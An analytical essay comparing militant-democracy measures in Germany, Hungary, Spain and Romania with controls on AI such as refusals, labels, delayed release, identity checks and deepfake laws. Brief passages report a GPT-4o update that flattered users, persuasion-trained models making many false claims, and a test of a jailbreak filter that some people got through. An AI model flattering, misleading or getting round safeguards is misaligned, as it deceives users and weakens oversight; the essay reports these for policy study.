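Mayors and district administrators in Lower Saxony run public authorities, and state law has long required candidates for these posts to guarantee their loyalty to the free democratic basic order. The Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Landtag beschließt Änderung des Niedersächsischen Kommunalwahlgesetzes* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for checking this loyalty, which the state parliament added in April 2026. If there are factual grounds for doubt, the authority that supervises local government examines the candidate and may use the domestic intelligence service's findings. The local election committee then decides.

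That summer the committees excluded five people, four from the AfD and one whom the authorities associate with the Reichsbürger, a movement that denies the legitimacy of the German state. They admitted other AfD candidates. Walsroder Zeitung's *Kommunalwahl Niedersachsen* (2026) explains that a candidate can normally challenge an exclusion only after the election, and a successful challenge may mean repeating the whole vote. Before the election, courts intervene only if an exclusion is absurd at first glance. Two administrative courts found no fault with the committees in August, and three of the AfD politicians lost their final appeals nine days before polling day, according to ntv's *Drei AfD-Politiker endgültig nicht zur Wahl zugelassen* (2026).

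The case for the exclusions is that a mayor commands staff and exercises state power, so the state may ask for the same loyalty it asks of other senior officials. The party survives, and voters can still elect its members to councils. ntv's *4 von 2.700* (2026) points out that the committees turned away only four of about 2,700 AfD candidates. But that comparison makes the committees look more restrained than they were, because most of those candidates must have been running for councils, where the loyalty check does not apply.

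Hans-Jürgen Papier, the former Constitutional Court president, warned of a "small party ban" in *Ex-Verfassungsrichter warnt vor kleinem Parteiverbot der AfD* (2026). A party ban needs six votes in the Constitutional Court, whereas an election committee consists of local people nominated by the established parties. According to a document published by the Niedersächsischer Landtag, the state parliament, such a committee is not an independent judge of a competitor's loyalty. This seems right, and late court review makes the problem worse. If a court finds next year that a committee was wrong, voters will have spent a year under a mayor they might not have chosen.

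The exclusions have a precedent in Ludwigshafen, which kept the AfD's Joachim Paul off its mayoral ballot in 2025; he lost in four courts within about a month (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz 2025). Verfassungsblog's *Der Ausschluss von AfD-Bürgermeisterkandidaten vor der Wahl* (2025) finds the judges' conclusions in this and a similar case understandable but democratically sensitive. Fewer than a third of Ludwigshafen's voters turned out, and about 9 percent of the ballots were invalid. These figures look like a protest, but turnout was likely to fall anyway because the previous mayoral election had coincided with a federal one.

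### Taking away one person's rights

DW's *Forfeiting basic rights under the constitution?* recounts the three cases, against four people, that the Constitutional Court has considered under Article 18 of the Basic Law, which covers the forfeiture of basic rights. The court rejected each case after several years. The government brought the first in 1952 against Otto Ernst Remer, a leader of the banned Socialist Reich Party, and lost in 1960. A case against Gerhard Frey, the editor of a far-right newspaper, lasted from 1969 to 1974, and one against the neo-Nazis Thomas Dienel and Heinz Reisz lasted from 1992 to 1996.

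The cases failed partly because forfeiture, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages describe it, is meant to prevent danger, not to punish. The court must therefore ask whether the person will be dangerous in future. After several years the answer is often no, because he has lost his following or the criminal courts have already dealt with him. The same research service thinks the article matters mainly as an appeal to citizens. Still, more than 1.6 million people signed a petition in 2024 to have it applied to Björn Höcke, the AfD's leader in Thuringia.

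The court has never ordered a forfeiture, so nobody knows what one would achieve. The record does show that a severe measure against an individual can be very hard to obtain. This difficulty protects people from abuse but makes the measure a poor tool in an emergency.

### Dissolving a militia

In 2007 ten members of Jobbik, a Hungarian far-right party, founded an association that set up a uniformed movement called the Hungarian Guard. The Guard's members marched in formation through villages with large Roma populations. About 200 of them came to Tatárszentgyörgy, a village of some 1,800 people, and the police had to keep them out of a street where Roma families lived. Hungarian courts dissolved the association, and its chairman, Gábor Vona, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

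In *Vona v. Hungary* (2013) the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the dissolution. The judges held that a state need not wait for violence if a movement has taken concrete steps that threaten other people's rights. The paramilitary marches went beyond expressing an opinion, because the villagers could not avoid them and had reason to be afraid. The judges also accepted that banning single marches would not have been enough, because the association organised the marchers. They added that a state needs stronger reasons to dissolve a political party than to dissolve an association, because parties have a larger role in a democracy.

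This measure is one of the easiest to defend of all those militant democrats have used. It protected identifiable people from something that was already happening, and it left Jobbik free to compete. But it did badly at weakening the movement. Activists soon announced a New Hungarian Guard, Jobbik won about 17 percent in the next general election, in 2010, and Vona wore the Guard's vest to the opening of parliament. Nobody can say whether Jobbik would have done better or worse without the measure, because the economic crisis and the collapse of the governing Socialists were also driving voters to the right.

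### Banning a party

Batasuna was the political ally of ETA, an armed group that killed more than 800 people in its campaign for an independent Basque state. Spain passed a new law on parties in 2002, and its Supreme Court dissolved Batasuna in March 2003. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2009, relying on the party's links with ETA and its support for violence, including its refusal to condemn attacks.

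The Venice Commission had adopted guidelines for such cases in 1999. They are not binding, but courts often consult them. The main ones are:

- A state may ban only parties that use violence, or advocate it, to overthrow the democratic constitutional order. Seeking to change the constitution peacefully is not enough.
- A party is not responsible for what its members do without its authorisation.
- Before applying for a ban, a government should ask whether the party is really dangerous and whether a milder measure would do.
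- A constitutional court or similar body must decide, in a fair and open procedure and on sufficient evidence about the party itself.

The ban on Batasuna fits these guidelines well, but a ban on a party that plans to end democracy peacefully would not, although German law would allow it. The Commission thus accepts a risk from law-abiding antidemocrats that Schupmann's containment is meant to remove. Its guidelines suit countries where governments have often attacked their rivals in court, but they would not have stopped a party like Fidesz, which came to power by winning elections.

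The third guideline is part of the proportionality test, which European judges use for most restrictions on rights. They ask four questions:

1. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim, such as protecting lives?
2. Does it contribute to that aim? It need not achieve it completely.
3. Would a milder measure work as well?
4. Is the gain worth the loss of freedom?

Under the third question, judges reject a restriction only if a milder alternative would be about equally effective. Suppose a ban on a militia would prevent ten violent marches and extra policing would prevent eight. The ban passes the third question, and the judges must decide under the fourth whether preventing two more marches justifies the harsher measure. Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how well the harsher measure works. Judges can resist such exaggeration only if someone has evidence of the measures'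 effects.

### What bans have achieved

The most obvious test of Batasuna's ban is whether ETA killed fewer people afterwards. ETA killed 23 people in 2000, 15 in 2001, five in 2002, three in 2003, and nobody in 2004 or 2005. Supporters can reasonably say that the violence did not increase as critics had predicted. But most of the fall came before the court dissolved the party. French and Spanish police were also arresting ETA's leaders, and the jihadist bombings in Madrid in 2004 made terrorism even less popular. Comparing the years before and after the ban cannot separate its effect from these other causes. ETA resumed killing in 2006, while the ban was still in force.

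The better argument for the ban is that it gave Batasuna's politicians an incentive to break with violence. They lost their seats and public money, and could return to politics only by making that break. In 2011 some of them founded Sortu, a party whose statutes rejected violence, including ETA's. ETA gave up its armed campaign later that year, and the Constitutional Court let Sortu register in 2012. The order of events and some of the politicians' own accounts fit this argument, but ETA was by then so weak that it might have stopped anyway.

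Batasuna's voters mostly stayed loyal. The party that preceded it on the ballot won about 10 percent of the vote in the 2001 Basque election. In 2005 Batasuna told its supporters to back an obscure communist party, which then won 12 percent. When judges kept its substitutes off the ballot in 2009, about 100,000 people cast spoiled ballots. In 2024 EH Bildu, a coalition that includes Sortu, won nearly a third of the vote.

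The Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Blok dissolved itself without being banned. In 2004 a Belgian court convicted three associations that supported it of helping a group that incited discrimination. When the highest court upheld the verdict that November, the party disbanded and re-formed as Vlaams Belang, with a milder programme and much the same leaders. Its share of the Flemish vote was 24 percent in June 2004, a few weeks after the first conviction, 15 percent in 2009, 6 percent in 2014 and nearly 23 percent in 2024. Depending on the dates chosen, these results could be used to argue that the conviction helped the party, hurt it or had no effect. The low point in 2014 owes a lot to the rise of a more moderate nationalist party, the New Flemish Alliance.

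*The Good, the Bad and the Voter* (2015), by Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese, was better placed to isolate an effect. In January 2009 a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered prosecutors to try the politician Geert Wilders for hate speech. The paper compares support for his party before and after the order and estimates that the party gained between one and five percentage points. The surprise makes other causes less likely, though Britain also refused Wilders entry a few weeks later, which brought him more publicity. The study supports the claim that prosecuting a politician can help him, but it provides less evidence about bans, since Wilders's supporters could still vote for him.

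Other researchers compare countries. Angela Bourne and John Veugelers (2022) compared West Germany, which banned the Socialist Reich Party, with Italy, which let the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement compete. The Italian party held seats in parliament for over forty years, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party descends from it. The German party's successors stayed tiny for decades. This contrast is encouraging for supporters of bans, but the two countries also differed in their experience of occupation, and West Germany soon required parties to win 5 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. Tim Bale (2007) compared Refah, Batasuna and Vlaams Blok and concluded that bans do not always turn out badly. His three cases are enough to refute the claim that bans always backfire, but too few to estimate how often they do.

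A ban reliably takes away an organisation's offices, bank accounts and seats, which matters a great deal if the organisation was running or funding a militia. Its voters and their opinions remain, so banning a party mainly to change voters' minds will probably fail.

### A scale of measures for AI

Controls on AI can similarly be ordered from mild to severe. The table also shows whether each measure reaches someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

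| Measure | What users lose | Does it reach a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content | Almost nothing | Only if the user leaves the label on |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Some answers, including a few harmless ones | Until somebody trains the refusals out |
| Verified access to a risky capability | Anonymity, and access for people who don't qualify | No |
| Delayed release | A new model, for a while | Yes, if the developer delays publishing the files |
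| Ban on a particular use | One use, with every model | In law, but the police must find the user |
| Withdrawal of a model | The whole tool, including lawful uses | No, because copies remain |

The evidence is best on labels and refusals, because researchers can test them by experiment. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) randomly labelled headlines as AI-generated in surveys of nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons. The label made people trust the headlines less, whether or not they were true. It therefore works as a mild warning, but it also harms honest people who use AI to write.

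To test refusals, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) sent 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round a model's safeguards to the same model with and without a filter. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filter and 4.4 percent with it. Since nothing else differed, the filter caused the drop. But blocking a prompt does not necessarily prevent an attack, and real attackers adapt. When Anthropic invited the public to try, four people got through all eight levels of a test version.

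The evidence on delayed release is much weaker. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. By the final stage, it had reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. We can't tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened without the delay.

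Companies can withdraw a model quickly if they run it themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days and restored the previous version, because the update flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, from a popular download site, but other people had copies and put them back.

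According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a European Union ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect in December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It does well on the proportionality test because the harm is serious, hardly any lawful use is lost, and officials can enforce it against app makers without reading anybody's conversations. Someone with technical skill can still produce such images on a private computer, but many offenders are schoolchildren who want an app that works with one click.

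It is too early to know whether the ban works. A good test would compare visits to nudification apps from EU countries with visits from elsewhere, before and after 2 December. If only the EU visits fell, the ban would be the most likely cause. Researchers would still have to account for people in the EU who use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be elsewhere, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

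### Users who switch to open-weight models

After Spain banned Batasuna, its supporters had to find another party on the ballot, where judges could also look for it. But an AI user who switches to an open-weight model may leave no public trace.

Such a user gives up only months of AI progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures come from benchmark scores, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be wider or narrower.

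A constant gap between closed and open-weight models only delays access to a dangerous capability. If the newest closed models can help somebody make a pathogen and open-weight models are always six months behind, in six months the same help is available to anyone who can download a model and remove its refusals, and it stays available however far ahead the closed models move. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Even if open-weight models had trailed by twice Epoch's larger estimate, they would have matched that model's general ability by the summer of 2026.

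Refusals are still useful, because many dangerous people do not look for the best tool. The Florida man who planned to kill his former girlfriend told ChatGPT about it, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to the service that had banned her. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, so most people use them through a hosting company, which can run its own filter. The people who switch are probably the patient and technically able ones, who are also the most likely to manage something as difficult as a biological weapon.

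### What a delay is worth

Defenders of these controls reply that even a delay of a few months can save lives. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) studied what happened in 1995 when American officials shut down two suppliers that provided more than half of the ingredients for the country's illegal methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions fell by half. These changes were so sudden and large that the shutdown almost certainly caused them. Dealers then found other suppliers. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen. The shutdown still helped people who would otherwise have needed hospital treatment in the meantime.

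Most of the benefit of delaying a dangerous AI capability depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance of a major attack every month. A six-month delay avoids a risk of about 6 percent but doesn't by itself make the months after release any safer. If defenders use the delay to halve the monthly risk, they avoid another 6 percent in the first year after release and continue to benefit after that.

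A six-month delay in a model's general release is often enough in cybersecurity. The developer can first give the model to the makers of operating systems and browsers, who can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help. But users also have to install the repairs, and hospitals and small firms tend to do so late. In biology the same delay achieves less. Even the Covid vaccines, which scientists developed at record speed, took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations in Europe and America. A delay of three to seven months could help a government to buy masks and improve its monitoring of new diseases, but it would seldom be long enough to develop a new vaccine.

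Delay also holds up lawful users, some of whom are looking for treatments. A developer that wants credit for delaying a release should therefore be able to name the defence that somebody is preparing and say when it will be ready.

### Identity checks for users of biology tools

Suppose a government wants companies to check the identity of every user of an advanced online tool for designing viruses and proteins, and confirm that each works for a recognised laboratory. Applying the four questions of the proportionality test gives a fairly clear answer.

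*Is the aim legitimate?* Yes. Preventing an epidemic is about as good an aim as a government can have.

*Does the check contribute to it?* The check would keep out an attacker with no connection to a laboratory, and it would give investigators a name. It would not stop an insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed any such check. The check would also do little to restrict abilities that open-weight biology tools already have, so the government should limit the rule to tools that can do something new and dangerous.

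The best milder alternative to an identity check is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, since a design is harmless until somebody makes it. Screening affects fewer people and also catches those who used a downloaded tool. But when Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins, many of the new versions slipped past the screening software. Even after the software's makers improved it, about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work still got through. An identity check therefore adds some protection beyond screening.

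The gain is probably worth the loss. The rule might affect tens of thousands of professionals, most of whom already show a pass to enter their building. Independent researchers would lose the most, so the company should offer them another way to qualify and a quick appeal. It should also store identity documents separately from records of what people design, and let investigators link the two only with a judge's approval.

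### Identity checks for every chatbot user

Suppose the government wants everyone who uses any chatbot to provide an identity document. Its aim of preventing serious violence and other crimes is also legitimate, but so broad that almost any restriction would serve it a little.

The best argument for the proposal is that the check would have made it much harder for the Tumbler Ridge attacker to open a second account after OpenAI closed her first. But it would do little about people who ask dangerous questions under their own names, and many others would go elsewhere. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. They compared Google searches in each state with a weighted mix of states that had no such law, which is a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison. Searches for the largest site that complied fell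 by 51 percent, while searches for its largest rival that did not comply rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent. Chatbot users who wanted to stay anonymous could likewise switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to do so.

The proposal does worst on the third question. Checking only people who request a listed dangerous capability, or whose account or device resembles one the company has banned, would cover most of the cases in which knowing the user's name helps. The government would have to show that checking everyone else would prevent meaningfully more harm, and nothing in the evidence so far suggests that it would.

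Even if it could show this, the loss would be very large. With a billion users and five minutes for each check, people would spend more than 80 million hours proving who they are. Around 800 million people worldwide have no official identity document and could not use a chatbot. Someone asking about an abortion, a violent husband or a plan to organise a strike would have to trust that nobody would ever connect the question to a passport, and companies cannot promise that. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos, many of them submitted to prove the users' age.

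## Restricting AI-made political speech

Unlike an identity check for users of biology tools, a rule about AI-made political speech changes what voters hear before an election. The politicians who write the rule may also be running in that election, which makes it the AI restriction most like a party ban. Whether such a rule is worth the risk depends partly on how much AI can change people's votes.

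### How well chatbots persuade

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models about one of roughly 700 political issues, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale, which weakens the case for the popular fear of personalised manipulation. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it to use many facts increased it by 27 percent.

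When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed with it. It also became less accurate, and about 30 percent of its factual claims were wrong. A small open-weight model with this training persuaded people about as well as a leading commercial one, so controls on frontier models alone would not stop a determined campaign from using the technique.

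*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models' arguments for candidates. In the main experiment, described in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by closer to ten points. About a third of the change remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

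These effects are large compared with those of television advertising. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) found that television ads moved vote choice by less than one percentage point. But the participants had agreed to talk about politics, and they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Most voters would first have to be persuaded to have such a conversation. A shift of a few points on a scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote.

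Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people vote, 2 percent of them have a long conversation with a partisan chatbot, and one in 25 of those switches to the candidate it promotes. Each of these 8,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 16,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election, and the net effect would be smaller if both parties used chatbots.

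The technology is still improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders. The paper also cites a vendor's case study of an AI campaign tool used in a 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Campaigns have apparently started to use such tools, but a vendor's account is poor evidence that they work.

Evidence from real elections is more reassuring but older. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI-made content in the British, French and European elections of 2024 and no sign that any of them changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the others cheaply without AI. Both studies cover public content made with much weaker models,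 and private conversations with a chatbot would leave researchers far less evidence to study.

### European and American starting points

Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights builds militant democracy into European human rights law by barring the use of the Convention's rights to destroy them. The German communists lost their case under it in 1957, and the European Court of Human Rights has since used it mainly against Holocaust denial and racist agitation. In 2003, for example, the Court rejected the central complaint of Roger Garaudy, a French writer convicted of denying the Holocaust, without weighing his freedom of expression against France's reasons for punishing him.

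Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets judges reject a free speech claim without weighing the speaker's rights against the reasons for the restriction, so the European Court of Human Rights now reserves it for extreme cases. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the court held that Article 17 applies only if the speaker is clearly trying to use free speech against the Convention's own values. Most AI-made political speech would not qualify, because someone who fakes a recording of a rival usually wants to win the election rather than abolish elections.

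Courts would normally judge such a case under Article 10, which protects free expression but allows restrictions that pass the proportionality test. Article 10 protects campaigners quite well. A Polish court ordered a local candidate, Zenon Brzeziński, to correct and apologise for claims in his campaign booklet, under a law that gave judges 24 hours to decide what was false. In 2019 the Strasbourg court ruled that Poland had violated his freedom of expression.

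The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to platforms rather than speakers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. An advantage of this approach is that no official has to rule on a particular post. But the law doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so a platform may remove lawful posts to be safe.

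American judges presume that the government may not restrict speech because of its content unless it shows that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. Even deliberate lies get some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The exceptions, such as fraud, defamation and incitement under *Brandenburg*, are narrow. A European government also has to justify a restriction, but it can do so by showing that the restriction strikes a fair balance between free speech and competing interests.

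### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

American law protects speakers, but a chatbot may not count as one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's suicide, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, which left the question open.

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment does not protect AI outputs, because no person with rights is saying them. Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, replies that listeners have rights too. For instance, the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from foreign governments, although the First Amendment does not protect those governments.

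Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect text that a person makes with an AI model as that person's own speech, but not to treat the model as a speaker. They also expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that only a machine can use. Their view fits a campaigner who drafts a leaflet with AI better than a voter who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better tax plan, because the voter isn't trying to say anything. Volokh's argument about listeners seems a better basis for protecting the chatbot's answer.

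If outputs are speech, a law that requires approval before a model's release is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts hardly ever accept an outright ban of this kind. They do accept some licensing systems, and Mark and Scher list the safeguards that such a system needs:

- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
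- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher favour licensing and think it could survive in court, partly because safety tests measure dangerous abilities, not opinions. They compare stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions to a ban on conduct, but concede that such instructions would still be speech, so the comparison doesn't settle much. Their better argument relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

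A licence that depended on a model's political persuasiveness would be much harder to defend. Testers could measure how much a model changes people's opinions, but a model that explains evidence well would also score highly. Officials could then hold back a model because it argued too well for their opponents. If Congress passes an approval law such as the MONITOR Act, it should limit the tests to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and exclude political persuasion.

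### Romania annuls an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23 percent of the vote. According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), two other candidates then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities published declassified intelligence files, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI.

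According to a summary of the files by the investigative outlet VSquare, about 25,000 TikTok accounts, 797 of them previously dormant, promoted Georgescu much more actively in the last two weeks of the campaign. Each used its own internet address to avoid detection. The files also described payments of $381,000 from one TikTok user to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. They were evidence of hidden coordination and money. Although the court's ruling mentioned AI, the files contained little about AI-made content.

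Later findings have complicated the story without settling it:

- In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.
- TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).
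- President Nicușor Dan presented an analysis of the annulment to European leaders in October 2025, as IPN's *Nicusor Dan presented in Copenhagen the report* (2025) recorded. Dan has since blamed "an infrastructure created by Russia" but has repeatedly postponed a promised public report, according to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*.
- Republicans on a US congressional committee used TikTok's evidence to dispute Russia's role and accused the European Commission of interfering instead, as Ernst (2026) reported in *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections*. A Commission spokesman called the accusations "utter nonsense," according to Spotmedia.ro's *Romania Not the Focus of US Judiciary Committee Report* (2026).

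The Commission, the regulator responsible for TikTok, opened a case against the company under the Digital Services Act in December 2024. Almost two years later, in October 2026, it was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The court, by contrast, annulled an election within two days of the files' publication.

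The Venice Commission set out standards for decisions like the Romanian ruling, though it declined to judge the ruling itself. A court should annul an election only if irregularities raise genuine and objective doubts about the result, though it need not prove that they changed the outcome. The candidates must have a chance to respond. The court must identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and it may not rely on classified intelligence alone. The Commission also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, although breaking the rules on campaign finance and transparency could.

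Even a strict court may find the standard for doubt easy to meet. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the hidden campaign would have had to win him roughly that many votes to account for his place in the runoff. But only 2,740 votes separated second place from third, so a much smaller distortion could have changed who his opponent was. That gave the court a reason for doubt whether or not Georgescu owed his own place to TikTok.

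The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argues in *Venice Commission* that the annulment violated several of these standards, and points out that nobody can appeal a Constitutional Court ruling. The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, answers that the ruling was not an isolated case in Europe and that it drew attention to the dangers of digital technology (ACTMedia, *Constitutional Court's head*, 2026). But one of her predecessors, Augustin Zegrean, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history in an interview on the second anniversary (Novacovici, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*, 2026).

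The best argument for the annulment is that it treated the candidates alike, since all of them lost their result and voters were to choose again. If somebody had secretly bought a large part of one campaign, a new election was a better remedy than letting the result stand. But the court should have given the public a fuller account of the evidence, especially since it had confirmed the same result four days earlier.

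### Romania excludes a candidate

On 9 March 2025 the Central Electoral Bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun by ten votes to four. It relied on the reasons for the annulment and concluded that he had broken a candidate's duty to defend democracy. The Constitutional Court upheld the decision unanimously two days later.

Excluding Georgescu was much closer to classic militant democracy than the annulment was, and harder to justify. The annulment required evidence that the election had been unfair, but not that Georgescu was responsible. An exclusion should require both, because he might have benefited from a campaign he did not control. The Venice Commission had warned that success on social media does not show that a candidate broke any rules. When he was excluded, Georgescu was under criminal investigation but had not been convicted.

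His trial opened on 9 September 2026. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of complicity in a plan to have people with military training turn protests in Bucharest violent. If they are right, he was far more dangerous than a candidate with fake followers. But the alleged plan cannot justify the annulment, which came before it. Proof of the plan could have supported his exclusion if the bureau had based its decision on it.

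Many of Georgescu's voters turned to George Simion, the leader of AUR, who campaigned as Georgescu's ally and won 41 percent in the first round of the rerun in May 2025. Simion lost the runoff to Dan by 46 percent to 54. Excluding Georgescu kept him out of office but didn't remove his voters' anger, and party bans have tended to have the same result.

### California's election deepfake law

More than half of American states have passed laws on election deepfakes. California's AB 2839 was one of the broadest. It covered realistic fake images, video and audio that were likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Almost anyone who received such material could sue whoever posted it and sometimes those who reposted it. Satirists were exempt only if they labeled the material as manipulated.

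Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the federal district court struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling reason to protect elections from deepfakes, but he found several faults in the law:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which favoured some viewpoints over others.
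- It did not require proof that anyone had suffered harm, and it let nearly anybody act as a censor.
- The state had not shown that milder measures would fail. It could have covered only lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or let only the injured candidate sue.
- The compulsory label could fill a whole screen, and for parody it "would kill the joke."

Mendez's reasoning is persuasive about the law's one-sidedness but weaker on corrections, which he thought could replace censorship. California's expert had testified that fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, and timing can make this worse. In 2023 a fake recording of a Slovak opposition leader discussing how to rig an election circulated two days before the vote, during a legal pause in campaigning. That left little time to answer it, though nobody knows whether it changed the result.

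Supporters of AB 2839 include the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) compares it to laws against impersonating officials. EPIC conceded that AB 2839 went further than those laws. Two free-speech groups, FIRE and TechFreedom, have urged the appeals court to uphold the ruling in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

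Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to deal with election deepfakes, as Spoto (2025) reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. He held that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

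Existing law covers some of the worst cases. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent thousands of voters a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, which did not require it to judge anyone's political opinions. The protection is incomplete, however, because a jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges in 2025.

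### Labels and the European Democracy Shield

Europe relies more on disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for obvious satire, so that the disclosure doesn't spoil the work. A separate regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to name their sponsor. It also bars sponsors from outside the EU from funding these advertisements in the three months before a vote.

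Labels restrict speech less than bans, but they do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Most of those people believed the label, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who weren't told. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that labels make people trust headlines less. Perhaps people check who wrote a factual claim but judge an argument on its merits. If so, labels are useful against fake recordings but have almost no effect on how persuasive a chatbot's arguments are.

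Disclosure rules can also reduce lawful speech. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply with the new regulation. Large parties can still reach voters through television and their own organisations, but a new party may have depended on cheap online advertisements.

In November 2025, the European Commission announced the European Democracy Shield, a programme to protect elections and public debate. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to share information about foreign manipulation, a network of fact-checkers, guidance on AI in elections, and a protocol for responding to incidents under the Digital Services Act. The Shield is a plan rather than a new criminal law, and much of it depends on voluntary cooperation.

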